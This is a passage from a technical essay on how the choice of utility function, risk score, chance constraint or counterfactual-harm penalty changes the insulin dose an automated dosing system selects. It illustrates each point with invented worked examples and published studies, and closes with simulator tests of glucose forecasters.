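where each loss is the drop in utility compared with an in-range reading. The left side contains only values and the right side only forecasts. With a low at −8, the losses are 9 and 2, so the ratio is 4.5 and the smaller dose is better. With a low at −5, the ratio is exactly 3. For the basal doses of 20 and 15 units in the first invented table, the break-even ratio is 2.5, because the larger dose prevents 20 highs for every 8 lows it adds.

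### Time in range and squared penalties

The simplest published score is time in range, the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL:

*u*(*y*) = (number of readings from 70 to 180) / (number of readings)

Time in range is 25% for 4 units and 75% for 8, so the larger dose is better by this measure. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* notes that time in range does not distinguish low readings from high ones. This makes its loss ratio 1. Diabetes specialists chose the two limits of the range as treatment targets. An engineer who maximises time in range makes a much stronger judgement that a reading of 20 mg/dL is no worse than one of 69 or 181.

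Squared penalties take account of how far a reading is from a target. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, use this one, adapted from earlier work by Bastani, with glucose *g* in mmol/L:

penalty = (*g* − 6)² / 5 if *g* is below 6

penalty = (*g* − 6)² / 10 if *g* is 6 or above

The utility is minus the penalty. Doubling the weight on low readings protects less than it seems to, because glucose has much less room to fall than to rise. A reading of 50 mg/dL is only 3.2 mmol/L below the target and gets the same penalty as 190 mg/dL. Even 20 mg/dL, which can be fatal, gets the same penalty as 233 mg/dL. The average penalty is 2.8 for a dose of 4 units and 0.9 for 8 units. Readings below the target would have to count about 8.5 times as much as those above it for the two doses to tie.

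Patek, Breton and colleagues (2014), in *Model-Based Control of Type 1 Diabetes in “Risk Space”*, describe the same asymmetry. A reading 40 mg/dL below a target of 110 carries a significant risk of dangerous hypoglycaemia, while one 40 mg/dL above it is well within the recommended range. A penalty can reflect this by weighting lows more heavily or by using a glucose scale that stretches low values and compresses high ones.

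### The Kovatchev risk function

The best-known rescaling comes from Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia. Kovatchev, Straume and colleagues (2000), in *Risk Analysis of Blood Glucose Data*, first transform a glucose reading *G* in mg/dL and then square the result:

*f*(*G*) = 1.509 × [(ln *G*)^1.084 − 5.381]

*r*(*G*) = 10 × *f*(*G*)²

Here *r* is a risk score, so the utility is −*r*. Three requirements fix the three constants. The transformed values of 20 and 600 mg/dL, roughly the limits of what a glucose meter can read, must be equally far from zero, and so must those of 70 and 180 mg/dL, the limits of the target range. The risk at 20 and 600 mg/dL must be 100.

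Another research group, Magni and colleagues, used different constants. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* gives their version as

*r*(*G*) = 10 × {3.35506 × [(ln *G*)^0.8353 − 3.7932]}²

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 50.3 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| 112 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 15.7 |

On the Kovatchev scale, 50 is about as bad as 250. The average risk is 11.8 for 4 units and 7.7 for 8, so the larger dose is better despite its 25% chance of a dangerous low.

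That result depends on the assumption that 70 and 180 carry equal risk. Kovatchev and colleagues made this assumption to derive the constants, although a summary of the *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* presents the equivalence as something the method determined. They chose the transformation partly to make skewed glucose data symmetric. It brought the readings closer to a normal distribution in 70 of 96 patients, but a symmetric distribution of readings is not evidence that the two ends do equal harm.

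Kovatchev and colleagues also tested the function against patients' later health. They used a low index, which averages the risk from readings below about 112 mg/dL, and a high index for readings above it. The 96 adults with type 1 diabetes measured their glucose for a month, then recorded episodes of severe hypoglycaemia for six months. The low index averaged 5.2 in patients with a history of such episodes and 2.0 in those without. The low index, that history and two measures of how fast the risk changed together explained 46% of the variation in later episodes. The high index correlated at 0.7 with glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about two months.

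These are good results for a warning score, because they show that each index tracks its own problem. They don't show how many points of high risk are as harmful as one point of low risk, which a dosing system needs. Doubling every low-side score would leave each index's correlations unchanged but reverse the choice between the two doses, because they tie when low-side risk counts 1.7 times as much as high-side risk.

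An error in the forecast could have the same effect. If the lowest predicted reading after 8 units were below about 39 mg/dL instead of 50, the 4-unit dose would be better under the original function. That difference of 11 mg/dL is about a third of the average error of Schürch and colleagues' insulin model, which was 32 mg/dL.

The constants also reflect a judgement about the target range. *Diabetes Technology* points out that the zero-risk value, 112.5 mg/dL, suits people with diabetes but is above the normal fasting level, which is below 100. For patients with low glucose after weight-loss surgery, *Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management* recalculated the function with a target of 70–140 and a sensor range of 40–500. A reading of 180 then scores about 20 instead of 8.

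### Other curves and other doses

Patek and colleagues approximate the Kovatchev function with a simpler curve:

penalty = 4405.6 × [ln(*G* / 112.5)]²

Halving glucose from 112.5 then lowers utility by the same amount as doubling it. They made the change mainly for computational reasons. In their model, the logarithm of glucose responds linearly to insulin, so by using a squared logarithm they can calculate the best dose with a formula instead of a numerical search.

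The penalty applies to one predicted curve rather than many possible ones, so it leaves out the variance of the forecast. In the two-dose example, variance accounts for 94% of the average penalty for 8 units.

The M-value, an older measure that *Four-Point Preprandial Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose for the Assessment of Glycemic Control* describes, also uses the logarithm of a ratio:

penalty = |10 × log₁₀(*G* / ideal glucose)|³

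The ideal is typically 6.7 mmol/L, or about 120 mg/dL. This curve has a slightly higher centre than the curve of Patek and colleagues, and it cubes the distance instead of squaring it. Neither change alone would alter the choice of dose in the example, but together they make 4 units the better dose.

Stemmann (2013), in *Predictive Control of Diabetic Glycemia*, a thesis on dosing advice for people who inject insulin, uses a penalty that rises in a straight line for high readings and much faster for low ones:

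penalty = 0.237*G* − 32.66 + 0.00006 × max(162 − *G*, 0)³

Stemmann set the constants so that the penalty is lowest at 126 mg/dL. The curve is convex (it never bends downwards), so the optimisation is guaranteed to find the best dose under her model. The curve also gives a usable penalty when the model predicts an impossible negative glucose after a large dose, where a logarithm would fail.

The table applies each formula to the same eight predicted readings. The penalties have different units, so only the two averages within a row are comparable.

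| Penalty | High reading as bad as 50 mg/dL | Average for 4 units | Average for 8 units | Better dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time out of range | Any above 180 | 75% | 25% | 8 units |
| Thomas and colleagues | 190 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 8 units |
| Kovatchev and colleagues | 250 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 8 units |
| Patek and colleagues | 253 | 1,483 | 990 | 8 units |
| M-value | 291 | 11.8 | 15.3 | 4 units |
| Magni | 400 | 6.5 | 15.3 | 4 units |
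| Stemmann | 406 | 14.7 | 20.6 | 4 units |

Every row uses the same forecast, so the choice of formula alone changes the dose. Few clinicians would defend treating 50 as only as bad as 190, but equating it with either 250 or 400 is defensible. Designers who adopt a published function because it is standard or easy to optimise may therefore determine the dose without noticing that they have made a medical judgement.

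A simulation shows the same effect over whole days. *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* trained one learning algorithm to control an insulin pump for a single simulated patient, using nine different scoring rules. With a rule based on time in range, the patient's glucose was in range 92% of the time but below 72 mg/dL 4.9% of the time. With a rule that scored any reading under 54 at −100, it was in range 88% of the time and low only 0.1% of the time. In both cases, the patient took 1 unit of mealtime insulin per 25 grams of carbohydrate.

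With less mealtime insulin, blood glucose was low 3.8% of the time after training on the Kovatchev function, compared with 2.4% under a standard regimen without learning. The results varied widely between simulated days, and the algorithm may have learned some scoring rules better than others, so the choice of rule may not explain every difference.

### Limits on lows instead of a single average

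Designers who can't agree on how much worse a low is than a high can limit lows directly with a chance constraint. A 5% limit on the probability of a reading below 70 mg/dL rules out the 8-unit dose under every formula in the table. STAR, a protocol for insulin in intensive care, uses a 5% rule of this kind.

A limit is easier to explain to clinicians than a logarithm raised to the power 1.084, but it still implies how bad a low is relative to a high, and that ratio differs for each patient. If a patient is certain to have a high without a dose, and the dose would give a 94% chance of an in-range reading and a 6% chance of a low, rejecting the dose is right only if a low is at least 17 times as bad as a high. When the risk of a low is below the limit, the constraint gives it no weight. If the utility is time in range, the system will then accept a 4% risk of a low to remove a 5% risk of a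 high, as if a low were at most 1.25 times as bad. The limit also ignores depth, since 69 and 30 both count as one low.

Chance constraints conflict with the independence axiom behind expected utility. Suppose one dose has an 8% risk of causing a low but a higher expected utility than a dose with no such risk. A 5% limit rules out the risky dose. But if a coin toss decides which of the two doses the patient gets, the overall risk is 4%, which is within the limit. The rule therefore ranks the safe dose above the risky one but below an even chance of either, which the axiom forbids. A designer may accept this inconsistency in return for a clear safety limit, but can't then claim that the system maximises expected utility.

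A tail-risk measure accounts for how severe the bad outcomes are. *Conditional value at risk* is the average penalty over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 5% of predicted nights. With four readings per dose, the worst quarter is a single reading. Its Kovatchev risk is 22.5 for 8 units and 18.0 for 4 units, which favors the smaller dose. Over the worst half, the average risk is 14.2 for 8 units and 15.8 for 4 units, which favors the larger dose. The preferred dose changes when the tail is about 40% of the distribution, so the choice of tail size can decide the dose, just as the choice of penalty can. The measure also depends most on rare outcomes, for which the model has the fewest training examples.

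Cai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimization Assisted Meal Bolus Decision Based on Gaussian Processes Learning*, give bad outcomes extra weight in another way. Their model predicts glucose after a meal, with an estimate of its own uncertainty at each step. A squared penalty applies on both sides of the target, but its weight on low readings grows with their distance from the target, up to a limit. Instead of averaging this penalty directly, they use

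cost = (1/*θ*) × ln(average of exp(*θ* × penalty))

in slightly different notation. When *θ* is close to zero, this is almost the ordinary average. As *θ* grows, the worst outcomes dominate. With Kovatchev risk as the penalty, 8 units is better at *θ* = 0.1 and 4 units at *θ* = 0.15. Unlike a chance constraint, this rule is still expected utility, because minimising the cost is the same as maximising the average of −exp(*θ* × penalty). The designer has simply chosen a steeper utility function.

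Thomas and colleagues keep their squared penalty as the main objective and add a separate requirement for low readings. They define a second penalty that equals the first for readings below 6 mmol/L and is zero above that. Their algorithm may change a patient's treatment only if past data show, with high confidence, that the change will not raise the average of this second penalty. If no candidate change meets this requirement, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the treatment stays the same.

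They tried this on one simulated adult with type 1 diabetes, adjusting the two numbers that convert meal size and current glucose into a dose. Over 200 trials, a comparable algorithm without the requirement often chose settings that increased low glucose, although its objective penalised lows. The constrained algorithm never did so, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. It did better partly because of its confidence test. Glucose varied so much from day to day that a harmful setting could look good in a small data set, and the test filters out such lucky results. The guarantee is approximate because the test assumes that averages of the data are roughly normally distributed.

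The requirement compares a new treatment with the current one, so it sets no absolute limit on lows. If the patient in the example now takes 4 units, the algorithm can't move to 8, because that would add lows. If the patient already takes 8 units, both doses satisfy the requirement, and the algorithm stays at 8 because 8 does better on the main objective. So two patients with identical forecasts can get different doses because their doctors started them on different ones.

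### Insulin still active when the scored window ends

Every formula so far scores glucose within a fixed window. Cai and colleagues predict glucose for the two hours after a meal, but rapid-acting insulin usually keeps working for three to five hours. A dose that lowers glucose quickly and causes a low in the fourth hour therefore gets a good score, even if the forecast and the penalty are accurate for the two hours they cover.

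A *terminal cost* corrects this by adding a penalty for the patient's state at the end of the window:

total cost = penalties within the window + cost of the state in which the window ends

Suppose glucose is 120 mg/dL after two hours, 2 units of insulin are still active, and each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the meal has no further effect, glucose will fall to 40 mg/dL. The Kovatchev risk is 0.1 at 120 and 36 at 40, so a dose that looks ideal at two hours is rated dangerous when the projected value is scored instead. The projection will be wrong if the patient is still absorbing food or is unusually sensitive to insulin.

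Cai and colleagues instead limit the dose according to how much insulin is still active in the body (insulin on board) and add a penalty proportional to the square of the dose. This penalty discourages large injections, but it is a crude substitute for a terminal cost because 10 units may be routine for an insulin-resistant patient and dangerous for an insulin-sensitive one.

Extending the window is another option. Patek and colleagues predict four hours ahead, but soon after a meal they set the weights to zero for up to the first three and a half hours, so that the system doesn't give extra insulin for a normal rise in glucose. When the weights are zero for that full period, only the last half hour affects the dose. The simulation with nine scoring rules ran for 36 hours to include the effects of insulin given after the last meal of the day.

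Dose penalties can also represent the burden of treatment, which patients care about. Stemmann's controller could recommend glucose as well as insulin, and for one of her three virtual patients she set the penalties on both to zero. With a two-hour window, the controller gave that patient 86 units of insulin a day and 152 grams of extra carbohydrate, about 600 kilocalories, to counteract it. A standard dose calculator gave 17 units and no extra carbohydrate. Time in range rose from 53% to 85%, so the plan looks excellent on glucose alone. Stemmann attributes the large doses to the missing penalty. When she capped each injection at 15 units, the totals fell to 48 units and 25 grams, and time in range was 78%.

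### Anticoagulants, where both sides are dangerous

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, also has a target range. Clinicians use a number called the INR to measure how slowly a patient's blood clots, and they usually aim for 2 to 3. A patient whose INR is too low is at risk of a stroke, and one whose INR is too high can bleed in the brain. Either can kill or disable within hours, so a formula built for one urgent danger and one that is mostly slow doesn't transfer to the INR.

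If a higher dose cuts the yearly risk of a stroke from 4% to 2% and raises the risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 2%, the break-even ratio is 2. The higher dose is better if a bleed is less than twice as bad as a stroke.

A single chance constraint works less well here than for insulin. A 1.5% limit on bleeding alone allows only the lower dose, which has the higher stroke risk. Adding a 3% limit on strokes excludes that dose too, so the designers would have to relax one of the limits, which means deciding how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke.

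## Whether harm caused should count for more than benefit missed

A bleed caused by warfarin and a stroke that more warfarin would have prevented can leave two patients with the same disability. If the outcomes are equally bad, expected utility counts them equally, even though the drug injured one patient and only failed to protect the other. Many people who repeat "first, do no harm" would consider the bleed worse. The asymmetric glucose penalties don't address this difference, because they count low glucose as worse than high glucose, whatever the cause.

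### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that harm caused should count for more than benefit missed. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either, so a system that maximises survival ranks them equally. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1, though they cite no survey of doctors.

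Their definition compares each patient's outcome with the outcome the same patient would have had under a *default action*, such as no treatment:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the treatment)

benefit = average of max(0, utility under the treatment − utility under the default)

Because of the max in the definition, one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. The table applies the definition to 100 patients, with survival worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default. It assumes that treatment 2 is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered without treatment as those who would not.

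| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Lives | Dies (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Lives | Lives | 50 | 40 |
| Dies | Dies | 20 | 10 |

Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals benefit minus harm. Here it is 0.30 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.40 − 0.10 for treatment 2. Maximising expected utility therefore means accepting one more patient killed by treatment for every additional patient saved. To change that rate of exchange, they subtract harm a second time, with a weight λ that they call harm aversion:

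harm-penalised utility = utility − λ × harm

At λ = 0 this is ordinary utility. At λ = 1 treatment 1 scores 0.80 and treatment 2 scores 0.70. In general, the system chooses a more harmful treatment only if the extra benefit is at least 1 + λ times the extra harm.

Ordinary risk aversion can't distinguish between the two treatments, because both give an 80% chance of life and a 20% chance of death. A designer could assign a lower utility to deaths after treatment 2, but would first have to know that treatment 2 is the harmful one. Richens and colleagues generalize this point to any objective that depends only on the context, the treatment and the actual outcome. They prove that, under mild conditions, patients' responses could change so that the objective selects a needlessly harmful treatment, even after retraining. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely. It also defines "needlessly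 harmful" by counterfactual harm, so it gives no reason for concern to someone who rejects that measure.

They also try the method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, with a dose-response model fitted to randomised trials. The best dose falls from 19.3 mg a day to 17.3 mg at λ = 100. Near the best dose, lowering the dose enough to lose 2% of the drug's effect on symptoms removes 90% of the expected harm. "Harm" here means only worse symptoms than without the drug, since the utility leaves out side effects. The 90% figure also depends on the model's assumption that a patient's random variation in symptoms would have been the same at a dose of zero.

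The amount of harm also depends on the default. If a doctor withholds treatment 1 against the guidelines and the patient dies, the doctor did no harm compared with no treatment, but did harm compared with the guideline treatment. Richens and colleagues say that no single default suits every case and leave the choice to the user. Designers therefore have to make value judgements about the default and λ as well as the utility.

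### Why a trial leaves only bounds

A trial of treatment 1 against no treatment would find that 80% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients survive. A trial of treatment 2 would find the same rates, however many patients it enrolled. Survival figures therefore can't show that one treatment harms no patients and the other harms 10 in 100. That difference comes from the description of how the treatments work.

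A trial cannot show the *joint distribution*, the share of patients with each combination of outcomes with and without treatment, because each patient is either treated or untreated. It gives only the total for each group, but these totals limit how small or large the harm can be. If 20 of 100 treated patients die, the harm could range from zero, if all 20 would have died anyway, to 0.20, if all 20 would have lived untreated. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that the limits coincide only when the outcome is certain under one of the two options. For example, if every untreated patient died, treatment could not kill anyone who would otherwise have lived.

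Records of ordinary care can narrow the bounds. Suppose a trial shows that 20% of patients would die if everyone got the treatment, but only 12% die under usual care, where doctors choose whom to treat. Then treatment must be fatal for at least 8% of patients who would survive without it, assuming the trial and the records cover the same kind of patient. Sarvet and Stensrud show that the same records are also useful to someone who ignores counterfactual harm. If patients do better when doctors choose whom to treat than when everyone is treated, a doctor's intention is informative about the patient, and a system can use it as part of the context.

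In very small trials, the random assignment itself gives a little information about the joint distribution. *Starting Small* (Christy and Kowalski, 2024) begins with a trial of two people, one treated and one not, who both survive. If both would have lived regardless of treatment, either assignment would produce this result. If the treatment saved the treated person, or would have killed the untreated one, swapping their assignments would have changed the result, so its probability was one half. The result is therefore twice as likely under the first explanation.

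Christy and Kowalski apply this reasoning to a 28-person trial of vitamin C for sepsis, in which treated patients had much lower mortality. The most likely explanation is that vitamin C was effective for 21 patients and unsafe for 7. They suggest this could help explain why ten larger trials had mixed results. That split is a best guess from 28 people, though, and the data are also compatible with no harm to anyone.

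### The interventionist view

Sarvet and Stensrud set out another definition of harm, which needs no joint distribution. A doctor does *interventionist harm* by giving a treatment with lower expected utility than the alternative, given what is known about the patient. A trial can establish that neither treatment 1 nor treatment 2 is harmful in this sense.

Sarvet and Stensrud argue that the interventionist definition of harm may be closer to how medicine already works. In medical ethics, the duty not to harm includes a duty not to impose undue risks, and the test is whether the doctor met a standard of due care. Doctors accept that a new drug meets this standard when trials show it is no worse on average than the old one, even though some patients would have done better on the old one. American malpractice cases ask whether the injury would have happened "but for" the doctor's act, which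 may seem to favour the counterfactual view. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that if courts require certainty, an interventionist can state the same test by saying that death was certain with the treatment and survival was certain without it.

Their most serious objection is that when the outcome is death, a policy that penalises counterfactual harm will in general lead to more deaths. Suppose an improved treatment 2 cures 85% of patients and kills 15%. Half of those it kills would have lived untreated, so the harm is 0.075, and at λ = 1 the treatment scores 0.775. Treatment 1 still scores 0.80, so the policy recommends it, and 20 of every 100 patients die instead of 15. Before treatment, every patient has a better chance of living with treatment 2, so a patient who cares only about surviving should want it. Recommending treatment 1 instead protects the doctor from causing a death but lowers the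 patient's chance of survival.

A defender can answer that some patients do care whether they die from the disease or from the doctor's treatment. But nobody could check whether the policy had served those patients, because when someone dies after treatment 2, we can't tell whether they would have lived without it. Sarvet and Stensrud object that public policy would then rest on groups of patients whose existence no one can confirm. Using bounds also requires choosing a decision rule, because planning for the worst case, minimising the largest regret and guessing the joint distribution can each lead to a different treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but they quote the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

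### Treatments ranked in a circle

In December 2025, Sawant and Stensrud published *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, which raises an objection that holds even if the joint distribution is known. They invent three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection without active disease, and rank the six possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Option | Less good outcome | Better outcome |
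|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (rank 1) | 5/6 still have latent infection (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant infection (rank 2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant infection (rank 3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

Their decision rule is to switch to a new treatment if it is at least as likely to leave the patient better off as worse off. If a patient's outcomes under the three options are statistically independent, strong antibiotics have a 58% chance of doing better than no treatment, weak antibiotics have a 58% chance of doing better than strong ones, and no treatment has a 69% chance of doing better than weak antibiotics. A doctor who followed the rule would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. The same cycle occurs under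 any joint distribution of the outcomes, because the three probabilities are always at least 50%, 50% and 67%.

Expected utility can't rank treatments in a circle, because it gives each one a single number. With the ranks as utilities, all three options score 3.5. In the published version of *Counterfactual harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2026) try two other sets of utilities that keep the outcomes in the same order. Strong antibiotics come first under one and last under the other. So using expected utility requires someone to decide how much worse each outcome is than the next, which the counting rule was meant to avoid.

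The argument is weaker against Richens and colleagues' own proposal than against the counting rule. Their measure weighs each harm by its size, and with a fixed default it gives every treatment one score. Even if the default changes after each switch, the switches can't form a circle, because each one requires the benefit to exceed (1 + λ) times the harm and so raises expected utility. The starting point can still decide the treatment, however. With ranks as utilities, the three tuberculosis options are equally good on average and each switch would harm someone, so any positive λ keeps every patient on whichever option came first.

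### Axioms for counterfactual utility

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) answer the charge that such preferences are irrational. They define an outcome as the treatment given together with what would happen to the patient under every available treatment. "Treated, died, would have lived untreated" and "treated, died, would have died anyway" are then different outcomes, so a utility can give them different values.

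Koch and colleagues prove that preferences among gambles over these fuller outcomes satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility, a result they describe as an immediate application of the original theorem. The fuller outcomes remove the circle because they make "strong antibiotics instead of nothing" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" different options. Someone can therefore prefer the first to no treatment, and weak antibiotics to the second, without having to prefer weak antibiotics to no treatment.

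That settles the charge of formal inconsistency, but it doesn't give a doctor a ranking of three drugs. Koch and colleagues show that pairwise choices can still form a cycle, with the first drug preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. They recommend comparing all three at once with a single utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. However, the preference between two drugs can then depend on how the patient would have fared on the third, even if the third is no longer available.

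The axioms also don't show that anyone should care about counterfactual outcomes. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil give the example of a choice between two games of Russian roulette, with a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. If a life saved by choosing the safer game counts half as much as one saved by choosing the other, and the outcomes of the two games are independent, the more dangerous game scores higher. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers look reasonable for a judge deciding whether to impose cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest for 14% of defendants and cause one for 12%, and the judge may give more weight to harm done by the state. The reply is only partly convincing, because bail burdens everyone who has to pay it. An ordinary utility that subtracts a fixed amount for imposing bail could also favour release, without considering what would have happened otherwise.

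The missing joint distribution is also a problem. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier proof that trial data can always determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is *additive*, meaning a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each treatment. A utility that penalises harm is not additive, because harm depends on the combination of outcomes. With two treatments, every additive utility recommends the same choice as some ordinary utility. A designer comparing two doses therefore either gains nothing from a counterfactual utility or needs information that a trial can't always supply. With three or more treatments, additive utilities can express preferences that no ordinary utility can.

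### A higher insulin dose that helps most patients

Suppose 100 similar patients take 15 units of basal insulin, and their doctor is considering 20 units. The numbers are invented, and the utilities are again 0 for a low night, 1 for a night in range and 0.8 for a high one.

| Dose | Low | In range | High | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units | 2 | 28 | 70 | 0.840 |
| 20 units | 8 | 80 | 12 | 0.896 |

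On the interventionist view, the doctor should give 20 units, and staying at 15 would be the harmful choice. On the counterfactual view, with 15 units as the default, the answer depends on λ and on which patients have the extra lows. If we assume that more insulin never raises a patient's glucose, six patients have a low because of the higher dose. The harm is 0.060 if all six would have been in range on 15 units, because each loses 1, and 0.048 if all six would have been high, because each loses 0.8. Without the assumption, the harm could be as large as 0.104.

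The higher dose gains 0.056 in expected utility. It remains the better choice under every possible joint distribution at λ = 0.5 and under none at λ = 2. At λ = 1, it is better if the six would have been high on the lower dose and worse if they would have been in range, but a trial can't show which is true. Overestimating the harm by a factor of two has the same effect as doubling λ, so a prediction error looks the same as a utility error here. Follow-up readings can correct the forecast for each dose but not the estimate of harm.

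The choice of dose also depends on the default. For patients already on 20 units, a reduction to 15 would lower expected utility and would itself cause harm by leaving most of them with high glucose. At λ = 1, if the extra lows occur in patients who would otherwise have been in range, both groups therefore stay on their starting dose. Thomas and colleagues' safety requirement had a similar effect.

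Better prediction can remove much of the disagreement. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients have failing kidneys, which clear insulin slowly, and five of the six extra lows occur among them. For these 20 patients, the extra lows from the higher dose lose at least 5 × 0.8 = 4 points of utility in total, and bringing high nights into range gains at most 15 × 0.2 = 3, so 15 units is the better dose on both views. For the other 80, the higher dose causes one extra low and gains at least 6.6 points overall, so 20 units is the better dose on both views unless λ is above 6.

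A doctor who still thinks that six extra lows are too many can express that view with an ordinary utility. The higher dose prevents 58 highs and adds 6 lows, so an ordinary utility favours 15 units if it treats a low as more than about 9.7 times as bad as a high. As long as extra insulin only lowers glucose, the number of lows it causes is the difference between the two observed rates, and a steeper penalty on lows can have the same effect as harm aversion. The two differ when a change prevents lows in some patients and causes them in others. For example, if the basal injection moves from bedtime to morning, 8% of patients might have a low on either schedule, but they would be different patients. If nothing else changes, every utility based on glucose alone rates the two schedules equally, while a counterfactual utility with any positive λ favours leaving the injection at bedtime.

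## Tests in simulated patients: when a forecast that predicts well picks the wrong dose

A trial gives each patient one dose at a time, but in a simulator researchers can run the same virtual patient through the same night twice, with different doses, and compare the glucose curves. They have used these paired runs to test whether models that forecast glucose accurately can also choose doses. Most of the models chose badly. Many predicted that more insulin would raise glucose, because they had learned from records in which rising glucose led to more insulin.

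### Seeing a dose and giving a dose

Suppose 200 patients each get 10 or 20 units of basal insulin, and half of them take a steroid that raises glucose. Suppose also that the larger dose lowers morning glucose by 40 mg/dL in every patient. Doctors give the larger dose to 80 of the 100 patients on the steroid and to 20 of the 100 who are not.

| Average morning glucose (mg/dL) | 10 units | 20 units |
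|---|---|---|
| Patients not on the steroid | 140 (80 patients) | 100 (20 patients) |
| Patients on the steroid | 240 (20 patients) | 200 (80 patients) |
| All patients who got this dose | 160 | 180 |
| All 200 patients, if everyone got this dose | 190 | 150 |

Patients who got 20 units had higher glucose on average than those who got 10, although the larger dose lowers everyone's glucose more. A model without data on who took the steroid would forecast 160 mg/dL after 10 units and 180 after 20. Those forecasts match the averages in the records exactly, but a system designed to minimize glucose would choose 10 units for everyone.

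The third row of the table describes *p*(*y* | *x*), the distribution of outcomes among patients who got dose *x*. The last row describes *p*(*y* | do(*x*)), the distribution if doctors gave *x* to everyone. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Interventional Flow Matching* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri, 2026) uses it to explain that forecasting glucose for treatment differs from ordinary forecasting because the doses in the records follow the habits of clinicians and patients, whereas a dosing system sets the dose itself.

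Within a given context *c*, the two distributions agree,

*p*(*y* | do(*x*), *c*) = *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

under two main conditions. One is *no unmeasured confounding*: the context includes everything that affected both the dose and the outcome. In the example, recording the steroid is enough, because within each group the larger dose goes with glucose that is 40 mg/dL lower. The other condition is *adequate support*, meaning that some patients with this context got each dose. If doctors had given 20 units to everyone on the steroid, the records would contain no evidence about 10 units in such patients. A model would have to extrapolate from the other group, who may respond to insulin differently.

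When both conditions hold, weighting each group by its share of all patients gives the effect for everyone:

*p*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *p*(*z*)

Here *z* is steroid use. For 20 units the average is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150 mg/dL, as in the last row. Researchers can check support by counting records, but they can't tell from those records whether a confounder went unrecorded.

Philosophers argue over a similar distinction. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one has performed it, while causal decision theory rates it by what it would cause. Learning that a patient got 20 units is evidence that his glucose is high, but withholding insulin for that reason would be absurd. Evidential theorists can reply that a doctor who has read the chart already knows about the steroid, so her choice of dose gives her no further evidence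 about his glucose. Both theories then recommend the larger dose for a patient with high glucose. The theories still give different answers in cases such as Newcomb's problem, where someone has filled two boxes according to an accurate prediction of which the chooser will take. A dosing program's choice depends only on its inputs, so neither theory supports basing that choice on the third row.

### The same four hours with a different insulin plan

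In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) tested seven forecasters with the UVA/Padova simulator. The simulator is a set of equations for how glucose responds to insulin and meals, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of preclinical trials of automated insulin systems. The researchers simulated 100 adults with type 1 diabetes for 15 days under a version of Control-IQ, a commercial program that adjusts an insulin pump's basal rate, suspends basal insulin when it predicts low glucose, and adds correction boluses. They trained the forecasters on data from 70 adults, used 10 others to choose the models' settings, and tested the forecasters on the remaining 20.

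For each of the 20 adults, Namazi and Shakeri reran the four hours after each of four points on day 15, which gave 80 episodes. They varied the insulin plan and kept the history, later meals and random events the same. The plans multiplied the basal rate by factors from 0 to 4, or added a bolus of up to three times the patient's average. In each episode, a forecaster had nine basal plans and fourteen bolus plans to choose from, including the plan that Control-IQ had followed.

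The true effect of a change is the difference between two simulated curves, and the predicted effect is the difference between two forecasts. Each forecaster's chosen plan is the one with the lowest Kovatchev risk, averaged over its four-hour forecast. *Regret* is how much higher the simulated risk was under that plan than under the best available plan. The table shows how often each forecaster predicted the correct direction of the effect at four hours, and its average regret.

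| Forecaster | Basal direction right | Bolus direction right | Basal regret | Bolus regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX (linear, one step at a time) | 4.7% | 85.7% | 4.94 | 3.85 |
| GRU | 9.5% | 76.2% | 4.68 | 3.06 |
| iTransformer | 6.1% | 47.8% | 4.59 | 3.66 |
| PatchMLP | 5.9% | 76.4% | 4.72 | 1.88 |
| AttenGluco | 5.5% | 61.7% | 4.48 | 1.96 |
| PatchMLP with a glucose-specific loss | 5.6% | 73.4% | 4.75 | 1.72 |
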